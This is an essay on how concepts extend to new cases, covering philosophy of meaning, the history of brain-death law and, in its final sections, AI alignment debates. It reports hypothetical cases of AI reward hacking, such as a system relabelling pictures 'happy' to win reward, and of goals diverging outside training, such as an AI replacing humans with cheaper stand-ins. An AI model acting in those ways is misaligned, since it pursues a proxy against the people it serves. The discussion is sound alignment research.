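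An islander named Edwin then sees an aircraft. If he first sees it in the air, he calls it an ave. When it lands and he finds it is a machine, he concludes that some aves aren't alive, and that by "ave" he had always meant a flying thing. If he first sees it on the ground, he says it isn't an ave. When it takes off, he concludes that some things besides aves can fly, and that he had always meant a bird. Either way, he doesn't think he has changed the meaning of the word.

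The aircraft flies, as birds do, but has a lifeless body, as stones do. An ordinary person could have either meaning, so we can't dismiss either as a trick like grue. Edwin has the same past in both versions of the story, and only the order of events makes him answer differently.

Jackman also gives a real example from Wilson. Around 1820, naturalists introduced the term "Grant's zebra" for a type of zebra in Kenya, and a few years later "Chapman's zebra" for a different-looking type in what is now Zimbabwe. They later discovered that the two types interbreed near the Zambezi river and gradually merge into each other. Jackman thinks that if naturalists had explored the Zambezi before going deep into Zimbabwe, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. The Kenyan zebras have striped feet and the Zimbabwean ones don't, so "Grant's zebra has striped feet" is true of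 the Kenyan type but would have been false if the term had covered the whole species.

Jackman concludes that later use helps to fix what earlier speakers meant. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future* criticizes this view and doubts the story, suggesting that someone who discovers that the aircraft isn't alive might stop calling it an ave, or not know what to call it. In another version of the story, Edwin finds a crashed aircraft, takes it for a house, and then gives up his belief that all houses are made of wood. The paper also argues that an islander could have meant the same thing all along only if he had some stable belief about the word that already covered future events.

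That last demand seems too strong. On Jackman's account, the islanders only have to treat their word as part of a shared practice that continues over time, which doesn't require any belief about aircraft. The doubts about how Edwin would react are more serious, because they concern how people behave, and neither paper reports an experiment. But these doubts add to the ways Edwin might go on, so they don't make it more likely that different learners would agree.

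### Lewis on natural properties

Several replies to the sceptic hold that the world, as well as past use, helps to decide between rival meanings. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) covers three possible faults in "grue": it refers to a time, it breaks some constraint on definitions, or it stands for an unnatural property. David Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) developed the idea of natural properties into a general theory.

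According to Lewis, things that share a natural property resemble one another in a real respect. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as electric charge, and other properties are more natural the more directly they can be defined in terms of these. A word refers to the property that best combines fitting people's use of the word with being natural. Green fits our use of the word "green" no better than grue does, but it is more natural, so "green" means green. "Plus" means addition for the same reason.

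This reply works well for many new parts. In the four-value example, suppose X1 = 5 is a state of the gas with more energy than any earlier one. It has more of the quantity that made 3 and 4 "high", so it is high too. But if 5 means that the portion is empty, there is no gas to be hot or cold, and natural properties give no reason to use either label.

The results for mismatched combinations are less clear. Birds share ancestry and anatomy, while flying things may have little in common except flight. Lewis could therefore say that "ave" always meant bird, and that Edwin made a mistake if he called an aircraft an ave. The drawback is that a whole island might keep making this mistake for generations while understanding one another perfectly.

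For the pair (1,3), "follow X1" and "follow X2" are mirror images, so neither is more natural. Lewis could reply that the natural quantity is the temperature of each portion, and that the whole gas has a temperature only when the portions agree. That would be a principled reason to answer "neither", but it wouldn't help someone who needs one number for the whole gas.

Lewis's theory is also about what words refer to, not what people will say. Alice and Bob might extend a word differently, and naturalness might make one of them right even though neither could tell which. The theory supports convergence only if learners are themselves drawn to natural properties.

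Jackman proposes an alternative for some of Lewis's examples. People in ancient Mesopotamia had a word we translate as "gold", although they knew nothing about gold's atomic structure. Lewis could say the word referred to gold because gold is a natural kind. Jackman thinks their use left several meanings open, and that we can retroactively apply our later version of the word to them. If their descendants had instead come to use the word for anything with a certain function, he sees no need to say those descendants had lost touch with its original meaning.

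### Boyd on mechanisms

Lewis's natural properties start from fundamental physics, which is far removed from biological kinds such as cats. In papers from the 1980s and 1990s, the philosopher Richard Boyd offered an account that suits biology better. He argued that many kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Cats have fur, claws and a particular skull shape because they inherit genes from other cats and develop in similar ways. No single property is essential, so a hairless cat is still a cat.

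This account handles new cases well if the familiar mechanism produces them. The first cat with curly fur was a cat because the usual process of inheritance and development had produced it, with one mutation. The same test applies to Waismann's giant animal. If its parents were cats and a growth hormone disorder made it so large, it is an extraordinarily large cat. We would not have this reason to call an animal a cat if an unknown process had assembled it from sand, even if it behaved like one.

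For the islanders, the mechanism supports reading "ave" as "bird", because inheritance explains why feathers, beaks and wings go together, and inheritance played no part in making the aircraft. But this assumes that they used "ave" for a kind with a mechanism behind it. If they only wanted a word for things that might drop something on them, the biology of birds would be irrelevant.

Mechanisms also don't determine whether "Grant's zebra" named the Kenyan type or the whole species. Zebras breed mostly with their neighbours and more rarely with those further away, so mechanisms hold both groups together, and either would have been a legitimate kind.

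Boyd's account explains why it is unclear what temperature to assign to the unevenly heated gas. Heat flow is the mechanism that keeps the portions of a gas at the same temperature. If someone heats one end faster than heat can spread, the portions have different temperatures. But the account doesn't tell us whether to use the average, the temperature of one end or no single temperature. Boyd accepted that some things would have only some of the properties in a cluster, and that no further facts would decide whether the word applied to them.

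### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

Learners might agree even without relying on natural properties or mechanisms, if they all prefer the simplest rule that fits their data. They would choose "green" over "grue" and addition over quus, because "green" and addition are simpler.

Simplicity doesn't break the tie at (1,3), where "follow X1" and "follow X2" are equally simple. For a new part, the simplest answer depends on how one describes the parts. Suppose the five values of X1 are just names, with no order. Then "low if X1 is 1 or 2, and otherwise high" and "high if X1 is 3 or 4, and otherwise low" both fit the data and are equally long, but the first rule makes 5 high and the second makes it low.

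If the numbers have an order, "high if X1 is more than 2" is shorter than either and classifies 5 as high. But someone who had called the new state 0 instead of 5 would get "low" from the same rule. In a real gas, heat flows from the higher states to the lower ones, so the order doesn't depend on how we label them. A simple rule combined with an order that anyone can measure gives an answer that learners can share.

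The sceptic answers that "simple" has no meaning until someone specifies a language. Goodman made this point with a second invented word, "bleen". It applies to things examined before t if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. A person whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green like this:

green = examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen

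In that language, "grue" is simple and "green" has to be defined using a date. *Sceptical Doubts and Puzzles* (2011) concludes that which words people count as illegitimate depends on which language they start with. If so, the same experiences appear to support incompatible generalizations for speakers of the two languages. Natural latents based on program length had the same dependence on language.

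Descriptions in terms of green and blue are formally symmetrical with descriptions in terms of grue and bleen, so we can't choose between them by arguing about the words alone. A device for detecting green needs only a sensor, while a device for detecting grue also needs a clock, which might seem to favour green. But the sceptic can equally say that the device without a clock detects grue before t and bleen afterwards, so it is the one that changes.

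However, learners don't start from words alone. The eyes of humans and other animals contain no clock that switches their response to colours on a fixed date, so these creatures will find green easier to learn than grue, whatever language they later use to describe it. This explains why people agree about the colour of the next emerald, but it doesn't prove that they are right. It also gives less reason to expect agreement between minds with very different senses, which might find different rules easy to learn.

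Goodman's own solution appealed to habit. People have used "green" in many successful predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so "green" is better entrenched. This explains why we prefer "green", but the islanders' two beliefs about aves are equally entrenched, so entrenchment doesn't help them choose between the two until they meet an aircraft.

Kripke rejected simplicity as an answer to his sceptic for a different reason. Simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses once we know what they state. His sceptic denies that there is any fact about what you meant, so if the sceptic is right, "you meant addition" and "you meant quus" don't state rival facts to choose between. Someone who cares only whether different learners will give the same answer can accept this and still use simplicity to predict that they will say 125.

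### Constraint in degrees

The most defensible position lies between the sceptic's view and the claim that every concept has a hidden answer for every case. On this middle view, the application of a concept is more constrained in some cases than in others, and one can often identify beforehand the cases where nothing constrains it.

The four-value example allows us to count. A few further requirements quickly reduce the 6,561 permitted ways to label its mismatched pairs "low", "high" or "neither":

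| Requirements on the labels | Ways to label the eight pairs |
|---|---|
| None beyond the definition | 6,561 |
| Swapping the two portions never changes the label | 81 |
| In addition, only whether each part is low or high matters | 3 |
| In addition, exchanging low and high parts exchanges the labels | 1 |

Only one rule meets all the requirements, and it labels every mismatched pair "neither". Two people who accept the requirements will therefore agree about pairs that are new to both of them, even though their data give no reason to prefer that answer.

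Whether to accept each requirement depends on what the label is for. A pharmacist keeping a batch of vaccine cold will call it warm if either half is warm. A cook defrosting a chicken will call it frozen if either half is frozen. Both treat the two halves alike but not low and high temperatures, and each gets a definite answer. They would exchange rules if they exchanged jobs, so their disagreement isn't a matter of taste.

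A committed sceptic can ask what makes it true that the pharmacist means "warm" in this way and not in some quus-like way. The same doubt applies to 68 + 57, yet people still agree on sums. For a claim about convergence, it is enough that people share the requirements and apply them in the same way.

Even where a concept leaves a choice, much of what people say with it can be definitely true or false. Jackman shows this by applying Field's idea that a word can partially refer to two things. In his example, "ave" partially refers to birds and partially to flying things, and a sentence is true or false only if it has the same truth value on both readings. "Some aves are tasty" is then true, because some birds are tasty and birds are also flying things. "Aves are found only on this island" is false on both readings. Only sentences such as "all aves lay eggs" are neither true nor false.

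The same method helps with Papineau's puzzle that nothing seems to determine which of a theory's assumptions belong to the definition of its terms. If all the possible definitions pick out the same thing, we don't have to choose between them.

Jackman also limits how far a word's use can shift without changing its meaning. A later use continues the old one only if it preserves enough firmly held beliefs and applications, and no rival use preserves significantly more. English speakers once applied "girl" to children of both sexes. On Jackman's account, the narrower modern use is not among the options the old use left open, so the word changed its meaning, and earlier speakers who called a boy a girl weren't mistaken. He suggests that by 1750 the use of "gold" may have developed enough to leave only one option.

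Several kinds of case support the moderate view. A concept clearly applies to a new combination when it applies under all its candidate meanings, as "green" does to the first green cube. When the candidate meanings give different results, an established purpose can still be a reason to prefer one. The purpose of avoiding illness settles what "poisonous" means for the strange mushroom. Once physicists could produce negative temperatures, the aim of predicting the direction of heat flow gave them a reason to prefer one definition of temperature. A concept can usually be extended to a case with a new part if that part lies on a familiar scale or comes from a familiar mechanism, but this is much harder if it does neither.

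The application of a concept to a new case is least constrained when the familiar parts of the case suggest different answers and people want the concept for several purposes that also favor different answers. Examples include the unevenly heated gas, Newton's "mass" at high speed, the copied person, and "death" once machines could keep a heart beating after the brain had stopped working. The competing answers in these cases are all sensible, so the arguments that rule out grue and quus don't rule out any of them.

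On Jackman's view, later speakers can settle some of these cases for earlier speakers, but only if the cases arise. He accepts that if the islanders' language had died out before any aircraft arrived, "ave" would never have meant either "bird" or "flying thing" in particular. Similarly, whether a concept applies to a mismatched combination that never occurs remains unsettled, unless people care enough to agree on an answer in advance.

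## What happens to a concept when an unprecedented case is brought about?

When someone brings about an unprecedented case, people can learn new concepts that fit it, but the case alone doesn't determine which of them continues the old concept. People have to decide that by finding out more facts and often also by making a choice, as they did with the concept of death after hospitals began using ventilators.

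A defender of natural abstractions might offer the relearning reply, which is that a concept doesn't need a settled application to cases that never occur. As long as every gas is at equilibrium, nobody needs to know the temperature of an unevenly heated one. Once someone heats one end of a container, unevenly heated gases become part of the distribution, and people who work with them will form whatever abstractions are now natural.

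### Snow and the last tree

Wentworth expects that if a prehistoric tribe from an island near the equator travelled somewhere snowy, they would immediately recognize snow as a kind of thing, even though they had no concept of it before.

He explains this by supposing that natural abstractions are few and far apart, so a rough indication is enough to pick one out. Having few candidates helps because a yes-or-no example can at best halve the number of concepts a word might stand for. With 1,000 candidates, ten well-chosen examples are enough. If the word could stand for any set of the sixteen pairs in the four-value example, there would be 2¹⁶ = 65,536 candidates, and a learner would have to hear about every pair. Babies need only a handful of examples to learn a word.

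Natural abstractions can also disappear. As long as many trees have similar DNA, the genetic sequence of one is informative about the others. Wentworth remarks that if the Earth were destroyed and only one tree remained, much of its genetic sequence would no longer be a natural abstraction, because it would predict nothing far away.

The snow example makes it plausible that people can learn new concepts when their environment changes, but it doesn't show that a new concept continues an old one. The islanders had no earlier word whose meaning was in question, and no agreements that depended on such a word. Suppose instead that a factory signed a contract to keep a tank of gas at 350 kelvin, when every tank had an even temperature. If one end of the tank later reaches 400 kelvin while the other is at 300, the engineers will quickly learn to talk about two temperatures, but they will still disagree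 about whether the factory has broken the contract.

Sometimes it is obvious how a concept applies to a new case. When people looked at wood under a microscope and found cells, they kept their concept of a tree and learned a new fact about trees, as Wentworth notes. The features by which they recognized trees still occurred together. Ventilators, however, separated the signs of death, because they allowed a patient's heart to keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working.

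### Three signs of one fact

For most of history, when a person's breathing, heartbeat or brain function stopped, the other two soon stopped as well. *Defining Death*, a 1981 report by the President's Commission, a US federal panel on medical ethics, explains why. The brainstem controls breathing, so when it is destroyed, breathing stops, and then the heart stops for lack of oxygen. If the heart stops first, blood no longer reaches the brain, which loses all function after 10 to 15 minutes. Except in the short interval before all three had stopped, any one of them was enough to tell whether a person was alive, so the concept satisfied redundancy.

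Two machines broke these links. A ventilator can fill the lungs of a patient whose brainstem has stopped working, and the heart can beat without signals from the brain. Shemie and Gardiner (2018), in *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination*, add that heart-lung machines did the reverse by keeping blood flowing to the brain while the heart was stopped.

We can treat circulation and brain function as two observables, each either present or permanently lost. Before ventilators, both were present or both were lost. Ventilators added a third combination, with circulation present and brain function lost. Exact redundancy would now require "alive" and "dead" to be the same label, as it did for "low" and "high" when (2,3) began to occur.

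The approximate conditions allow the distinction to remain, but they don't determine where it falls, as with the rare mismatched pairs in the four-value example. As long as patients with circulation but no brain function are rare, "alive" can follow either circulation or brain function with only a tiny error.

### From irreversible coma to a uniform act

The French physicians Mollaret and Goulon described patients of this kind in 1959. According to *Brain death*, a clinical overview, these patients were in a coma, didn't breathe unaided and had no brainstem reflexes or electrical activity in the brain. Mollaret and Goulon called the condition *coma dépassé*, "a state beyond coma". Giving the mismatched combination its own name left open whether the patients were alive.

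American courts at the time still judged death by breathing and heartbeat. In 1958, the Supreme Court of Arkansas decided a case in which a car accident had killed a man at once and left his wife unconscious until she died 17 days later. An interested party argued that both had died in the accident because both had lost the power to will at the same instant. The court refused to hear medical evidence for this. It held that a person who is breathing, though unconscious, is not dead, and treated this as settled science.

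*A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), by an ad hoc committee of Harvard Medical School, proposed to make irreversible coma "a new criterion for death". It listed the signs that a brain had permanently stopped working: no response even to intense pain, no movement or unaided breathing, and no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would confirm the diagnosis. Doctors were to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out low body temperature and sedative drugs as causes.

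The committee also explained that the absence of a heartbeat had been a "sufficiently accurate" criterion because the brain used to die within minutes of the heart. This was no longer so once machines could keep the heart going. That change was a reason to reconsider the old criterion, but not a reason to base the new one on the brain. The committee gave practical grounds for that choice. Comatose patients placed a heavy burden on their families and on hospitals short of beds, and obsolete criteria could lead to controversy over organs for transplantation.

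The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law for US states to adopt, followed in 1980. The American Medical Association, the American Bar Association and the President's Commission had all approved it by July 1981. Under the Act, a person is dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, including the brainstem. Like the rule "low if either part is low" from the four-value example, the Act gives every combination a label, and it counts the ventilated patient without brain function as dead.

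In *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, the neurologist James Bernat (2023) recalls that he and two colleagues objected to this structure at the time. They thought the law should contain a single criterion, the loss of brain functions, and treat the loss of circulation as a test for it when no machine was supporting the patient's breathing. Most states still adopted the Act with little or no change. *Death pluralism*, a proposal about how to define death, reports that at least 83 countries have procedures for determining death by the state of the brain.

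### More signs come apart

The new criterion also turned out to combine several functions that can be lost separately. "All functions of the entire brain" includes the release of hormones by the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. Bernat reports that up to half of patients whom the standard tests identify as brain-dead still release enough of one hormone to prevent diabetes insipidus. On a literal reading of the Act, these patients are alive. Yet no country requires doctors to test for the loss of such hormones, according to Scientific American.

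Britain uses a different criterion, the loss of brainstem function. This nearly always gives the same result as the American one, except in rare patients whose brainstem has failed while the upper parts of the brain have escaped damage. Some philosophers prefer a third criterion, the permanent loss of consciousness. Together with circulation, that makes four rules:

| Condition of the patient | Circulation | All brain functions | Brainstem | Consciousness |
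|---|---|---|---|---|
| No circulation or brain function | dead | dead | dead | dead |
| On a ventilator, no brain function | alive | dead | dead | dead |
| The same, but with some hormone release | alive | alive | dead | dead |
| Brainstem destroyed, upper brain spared | alive | alive | dead | uncertain |
| Permanent vegetative state | alive | alive | alive | dead |

In earlier centuries, few people could have stayed long in any of the last four conditions. Queen Victoria died in 1901 under all four rules.

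The word "irreversible" was also ambiguous. The loss of a function is irreversible if nobody could restore it, and permanent if it won't return by itself and nobody will try to restore it. Some people donate organs after doctors withdraw life support and circulation stops. Doctors usually declare these donors dead about five minutes later, when the loss of circulation is permanent but not yet irreversible, so whether the donors are legally dead depends on which kind of loss the Act requires. Alexander Capron, who directed the President's Commission's staff, told Bernat that they had used the two words interchangeably in the report. He later said that they had meant "permanent".

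In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission, which produced the original Act, began to consider revising it. NYU Langone reports that the commission invited more than 100 outside experts to take part and received comments from 41 organizations in the first seven months of 2023. Scientific American describes widespread support for changing the Act, but says that the commission paused the work indefinitely that autumn because it feared that people's views of death were too diverse for states to adopt the result. Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, officers of the drafting committee, confirmed the pause in *By Statute or by Common Law?* (2024). *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on a history of the Act published in late 2025, treats the effort as abandoned.

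The 1980 wording therefore remains the model for state law, although practice has moved away from it. The American Academy of Neurology's 2023 guideline allows doctors to declare death even if the brain still releases hormones. Since 1991, New Jersey has exempted families whose religion rejects brain death, so a patient there can be legally alive in a condition that would make them legally dead in most other states.

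### Discovered or chosen?

Shemie and Gardiner describe the change as a journey of discovery from breathing to circulation and then to the brain, and part of it was discovery. Patients whose hearts stop during surgery wake up afterwards, so a heartbeat can't be necessary for life. Doctors also learned by observation which comatose patients would never wake. Shemie and Gardiner even find the modern view in the twelfth-century physician and rabbi Maimonides, who concluded that people die when they are decapitated, not when their blood stops flowing.

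But heart surgery is evidence only against defining life by heartbeat. The machine keeps the patient's blood moving, so someone who defines life by circulation can still say the patient is alive throughout. Defining life by circulation and defining it by brain function give different answers for a patient who has circulation but no brain function, and discovering that such a patient will never wake doesn't settle which answer is right.

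In the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018), Truog says the Harvard committee was confident that it could identify patients who would never wake up, but it isn't obvious that such patients are dead. *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* objects that the committee needed a coherent account of why the failure of one organ amounts to the death of the whole organism. The committee had observed only that an organ that can never work again is for practical purposes dead, which is true of a brain but doesn't settle whether the person is dead.

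Its advice on procedure also suggests a choice. It recommended that doctors declare death before switching off the ventilator, because otherwise, under a strict application of existing law, they would be switching it off on someone still alive.

Supporters of the Act later supplied the missing account by arguing that the brain integrates the workings of the body, which soon fails without it. The President's Commission reported that an adult's heart usually stops within two to ten days of the loss of all brain functions, even on a ventilator. If that were always true, the signs would still agree after a short wait. But according to *The Enigma of Brain Death*, it became clear while the commissioners were debating the revision that biological life can continue for years after a diagnosis of brain death.

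If people had adopted the criterion only because of this evidence, they should then have reconsidered it. But the drafting committee had already rejected removing the brain criterion. It also agreed that where the law and the best accepted medical practice differ, the law should generally change. Defenders have another argument, which Bernat favours, that brain death ends the functions that make a body a single organism, even if machines keep its parts alive. Critics accept that death is the end of the organism as a whole but think that the organism survives brain death. How long a body lasts doesn't obviously decide between these views.

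The old concept of death could reasonably be extended in more than one way, even within a single tradition. Two rabbis testified to the President's Commission about Jewish law, whose texts don't discuss brain death directly. One concluded that death requires blood to stop flowing. The other regarded the complete loss of brain function as a kind of decapitation, and therefore as death.

The history fits a mixed answer. Facts about heart surgery and recovery from coma excluded some rules for declaring death, and practical needs made others unattractive. That still left a real choice about what to count as death. The philosopher Daniel Wikler advised the President's Commission that people might agree on a policy without agreeing on the concept, which is roughly what happened.

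A choice of this kind can also create redundancy. Wentworth accepts that an otherwise unnatural concept can become natural if influential people use it, because it then helps to predict what happens elsewhere. For example, a legal definition of death makes the death certificate, the transfer of an estate and the end of medical treatment all indicate the same legal status. Someone who arrived in the United States today could learn the legal concept from those regularities without being able to tell that lawmakers might have drawn the line elsewhere.

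### Armstrong on splintered concepts

Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before joining the company Aligned AI, gives a general account of such changes in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. He defines *model splintering* as what happens when the features or concepts someone built a goal on break down, and *concept extrapolation* as the task of extending a concept beyond the point where it breaks down. He worries that an AI system may keep pursuing a goal in its original form after its understanding of the world has changed.

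In his example, a system receives a reward for producing pictures of happy people. Every smiling face in its training pictures has the word "happy" written on it, and every other face has the word "sad". The system then learns to change the writing, so it can put "happy" on a picture of an unsmiling face. Its training doesn't indicate whether that picture deserves a reward.

Armstrong's formal version requires a new goal to agree with the old one wherever the old description applied. Applied to death, let c be 1 if a patient has circulation and 0 if not, and let b do the same for brain function. Suppose that the old goal gave a living person the value 1 and a dead one the value 0. For any weight w between 0 and 1, the following rule preserves those values:

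value = w × c + (1 − w) × b

The value is 1 if both functions are present and 0 if both have gone. For a patient with circulation alone, the value is w. Earlier cases cannot determine w, however many there are, because c and b were equal in all of them.

Which rival goals deserve attention depends on which features stop occurring together. Armstrong describes pictures with two zeros, one above the other, labeled "zero", and pictures with two ones labeled "one". People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but each curve of each digit would also predict the label. If new pictures show a zero above a one, the learner has to choose between the upper and lower digits. If they instead join the left half of one digit to the right half of another, it has to choose between halves. The new pictures can reveal which choice the learner faces even if nobody labels them. This usefully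 adds to the relearning reply by explaining how unprecedented cases show people which choice they face, though it doesn't explain how to make that choice.

Armstrong thinks that some concepts have only one real successor. A car in a new colour is still a car, and he thinks energy and inertial mass had clear successors in relativity, although "mass" had two candidates. He says temperature has two successors, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of heat or cold. Physicists have disagreed about how to define the physical quantity for systems with negative temperatures. Armstrong also suggests that physics may be a misleading example, because people might have discarded other possible successors.

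When several concepts replace an old one, people may care about any of them. In the case of death, relatives may care whether the patient will ever wake, while a priest may care whether the body still lives. A surgeon needs to know whether removing the heart would kill someone. Before ventilators, one word covered all these concerns, so nobody had to say which mattered most.

### Combining the candidates

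Armstrong's response starts with finding candidate continuations of the concept. He thinks including the right one is often harder than choosing it from the list. In his view, a system that hesitates between making videos of happy people and making actual people happy has already solved most of the problem.

He then suggests acting conservatively across the candidates, for example by adding up the logarithms of how well each one does. Suppose a system must divide 100 units of effort between two goals, weighted 51% and 49%. Maximizing the weighted sum of the units puts all the effort into the first goal. If the system maximizes the weighted sum of their logarithms instead, it gives the first goal 51 units and the second 49. With logarithms, each additional unit adds less to a goal's score, so it is never worth neglecting either goal completely.

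This works less well for a decision that can't be divided, such as whether to switch off a ventilator. A hospital could declare death only when every criterion agrees. That would avoid treating a living person as dead, but it would also keep many patients on machines after their families and doctors considered them dead, and it would reduce the supply of organs. Which policy is more cautious depends on which mistake seems worse.

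Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong, raised a different objection. Suppose he wants a high bank balance. That goal could continue as wanting a high balance forever, or as wanting a low one once the Bitcoin blockchain, a growing public record of transactions, reaches a certain length. After that point, whatever satisfies one goal frustrates the other, so no compromise between them is possible.

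Armstrong agrees that his method, which he calls a placeholder, doesn't work for strictly opposed goals. He would ignore sudden reversals unless there were evidence for them, just as people ignore "grue". He also expects strange candidates to cancel out. If one candidate sets the value of human life to zero from tomorrow and another doubles it, their average is the present value. But Filan replies that a candidate that keeps the present value and one that reverses it average to zero. The result depends on the candidates' initial weights, so averaging can't replace a judgment about which continuations are reasonable.

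To make that judgment, Armstrong considers simplicity, the pattern of people's other values, and their meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Most people would say they don't want their values to reverse when a blockchain grows. This seems a good answer to Filan's example, and it doesn't require a perfect theory of value.

Meta-preferences help less when they conflict too. The President's Commission wanted one standard of death for every state because it thought the standard rested on universal biological facts. New Jersey's exemption instead gives priority to a family's religious beliefs. Many people value both consistency and religious freedom and have no settled rule for trading one against the other. Armstrong recognizes the general difficulty, since he says that judging whether people have extrapolated *well* depends on values that they also have to extrapolate.

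Asking people which continuation they want wouldn't be enough either. Armstrong regards human feedback as a stopgap for current systems, and distinguishes cases where people know an answer that the system lacks from cases where people's own preferences are unclear. The Uniform Law Commission consulted widely and still couldn't find a definition that it expected the states to accept.

Armstrong also mentions the option of not creating the troublesome case. He points out that the concept of human rights has been fairly easy to extend, partly because humans are clearly distinct from other animals. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, or someone bred highly intelligent chimpanzees, people would have to decide which rights applied to them. They can avoid the decision about chimpanzees by not breeding highly intelligent ones. Avoiding the dispute about brain death in the same way would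 have meant giving up the ventilator, which has saved many people whose brains recovered.

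## Do AI systems and people extend shared concepts in the same way?

AI systems and people don't always extend shared concepts in the same way, and even nearly identical AI systems can agree about ordinary cases but disagree about unusual ones. Experiments can measure these differences only for cases that researchers produce, so they give indirect evidence about cases that never occur.

The question matters in AI alignment because people hope to give AI systems goals stated in human concepts, such as keeping people healthy. A capable system might pursue that goal by creating situations that are not in its training data or in human history. If its version of "healthy" differs from ours in those situations, it could achieve its goal and leave people in a condition none of us would call healthy. Armstrong's system that wrote "happy" on pictures of unsmiling faces was a small example of this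 problem.

### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on the dangers of AI, to the natural abstraction hypothesis. He thinks Yudkowsky basically rejects it and expects AI systems to use concepts very unlike ours, at least where it matters. Wentworth thinks that view has about a 10% to 20% chance of being right.

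Wentworth argues that if the natural abstraction hypothesis fails, a faithful translation of a human concept into an AI system's own concepts might be too long for the system to hold. More realistically, it would be so long that people would need great precision to instil it. The system then couldn't reliably follow instructions. If its goal were to keep humans around, it would preserve whatever fitted its own concept of a human, and might replace us with something that fitted that concept but needed fewer resources. Its goals would diverge from ours outside the training data. Wentworth considers a 99% probability of doom reasonable in such a world.

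If the hypothesis holds, a powerful system could translate most human concepts faithfully, and the translations wouldn't be extremely long. This would make many technical approaches to alignment possible again, though it wouldn't make the system safe.

Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is more moderate than the view Wentworth attributes to him. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI system. He expects larger differences in concepts about actions, and the largest in reflective concepts, which depend on the thinker's own internals. For example, how easy something is to understand depends on who is trying to understand it, so a system that never experiences effort might have no concept of ease. Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility (roughly, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

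Another commenter replied that an AI system has to predict people, who act partly on their values, so it will probably represent those values. Similarly, knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps a teacher predict students' mistakes. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to learn what people value in situations where people act, but a weaker one for situations that no one has ever been in, since there is no behaviour to predict.

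Yudkowsky also doubts that current training methods can reliably aim a system at a chosen concept, even if the system has that concept. Wentworth agrees, so neither thinks that shared concepts would be enough.

### How far the translation theorem goes

The translation theorem supports part of Wentworth's optimistic case. If a human concept is a natural latent, and an AI system makes the same predictions as people about the same observables, then the latents the system uses to explain those observables determine the concept. But the theorem doesn't show that most human concepts are natural latents, and the reflective concepts that worry Yudkowsky may be among the least likely to be. It also doesn't limit the length of the translation, and Wentworth's case depends on the translation being reasonably short. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the agents still have to work out which words refer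 to natural latents over which parts of the world.

The theorem requires equal predictions, which is a particular difficulty for powerful AI because people want such systems partly for their better predictions. Suppose a doctor gives every patient with certain symptoms a 30% chance of a heart attack, while an AI system gives some of them 2% and others 90%, based on details of a scan that the doctor thinks are irrelevant. The theorem doesn't apply here because the doctor and the system disagree about how the scan is related to the heart attack. One commenter under Wentworth's post expects any system with much lower prediction error than ours to need very different concepts, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

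Even when every condition holds, the guarantee covers only configurations with positive probability. In Wentworth's pessimistic story, goals diverge outside the cases that people and the AI system expect, so ruling out that story requires another argument.

### When no one is there to ask

As an extreme example, Wentworth imagines an AI system that models the whole world as quantum fields. Because people are part of the world, the system could predict what they say and do without using a concept such as "company" or "person".

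A commenter asked why this would matter. Suppose we tell an AI system to improve a company in a way that we would accept after long deliberation. The system could predict how we would answer if asked whether a result was acceptable or still counted as the same company. It could then follow the instruction regardless of which concepts it used internally.

Another commenter replied that this works only while there is a real person whose answers the system can predict. When no one is present, human approval becomes "purely counterfactual", and the system has to rely on a learned substitute for the person. During training, the substitute only had to match people's answers when people were there to give them.

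For example, a system might have learned to aim for "what people would approve of" or for "what makes people say yes". If people in training say yes exactly when they approve, both goals fit the data equally well. In a situation without people, the second goal gives no guidance, unless the system extends it in a way its training never tested.

A third participant in the discussion thought that someone could always be present to check. He also expected training on huge amounts of English text to give a system a solid translation between its own concepts and English. He pointed out that developers hold back some data to test how well a system generalizes. But developers usually take this data from the same source as the training data, so an accidental regularity in one is likely to appear in the other, and a system can pass the test by relying on it.

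### Asking directly how AI systems generalize

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, objected in the same discussion that the natural abstraction hypothesis is an unnecessary step in the argument. She wasn't sure what it would mean for the hypothesis to be true or false. She preferred to ask directly how likely AI systems are to generalize catastrophically, and to answer by induction from their behaviour so far. That behaviour gave her no reason to expect catastrophe.

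An exchange in the comments on another post, *Abstractions are not Natural*, helps clarify what would make the hypothesis false. The post argues that systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems are similar, not because of any fact about the world. It describes a game on a six-by-six grid, where a player can turn each pixel black or white. One player scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Another scores for a white rim and a black centre. If both have to keep their programs short, the first will probably use the concept "top half", which is of no use to the second.

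Wentworth replied that, to converge, systems need to interact with mostly the same environment, but don't need the same goals or senses if they are capable enough. People can't see radio waves, for instance, but learned to use them. If systems with general-purpose capabilities failed to converge because they had different goals or constraints, he would count that as evidence against the hypothesis. The players of the pixel game are too specialized to provide a fair test.

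Players who share the concept "top half" could still extend it differently. If the grid gained a seventh row, one player might count only the first three rows as the top half, while another might count every row above the last three. Games on the original grid would not reveal this difference.

Belrose's approach works well for cases that resemble past ones, because it needs no theory of concepts. For unprecedented cases, anyone using induction has to assume which resemblances matter, as the example of grue showed. The natural abstraction hypothesis is one proposal about which resemblances matter to many different learners, and it also needs evidence from how trained systems behave.

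### A hundred copies of BERT

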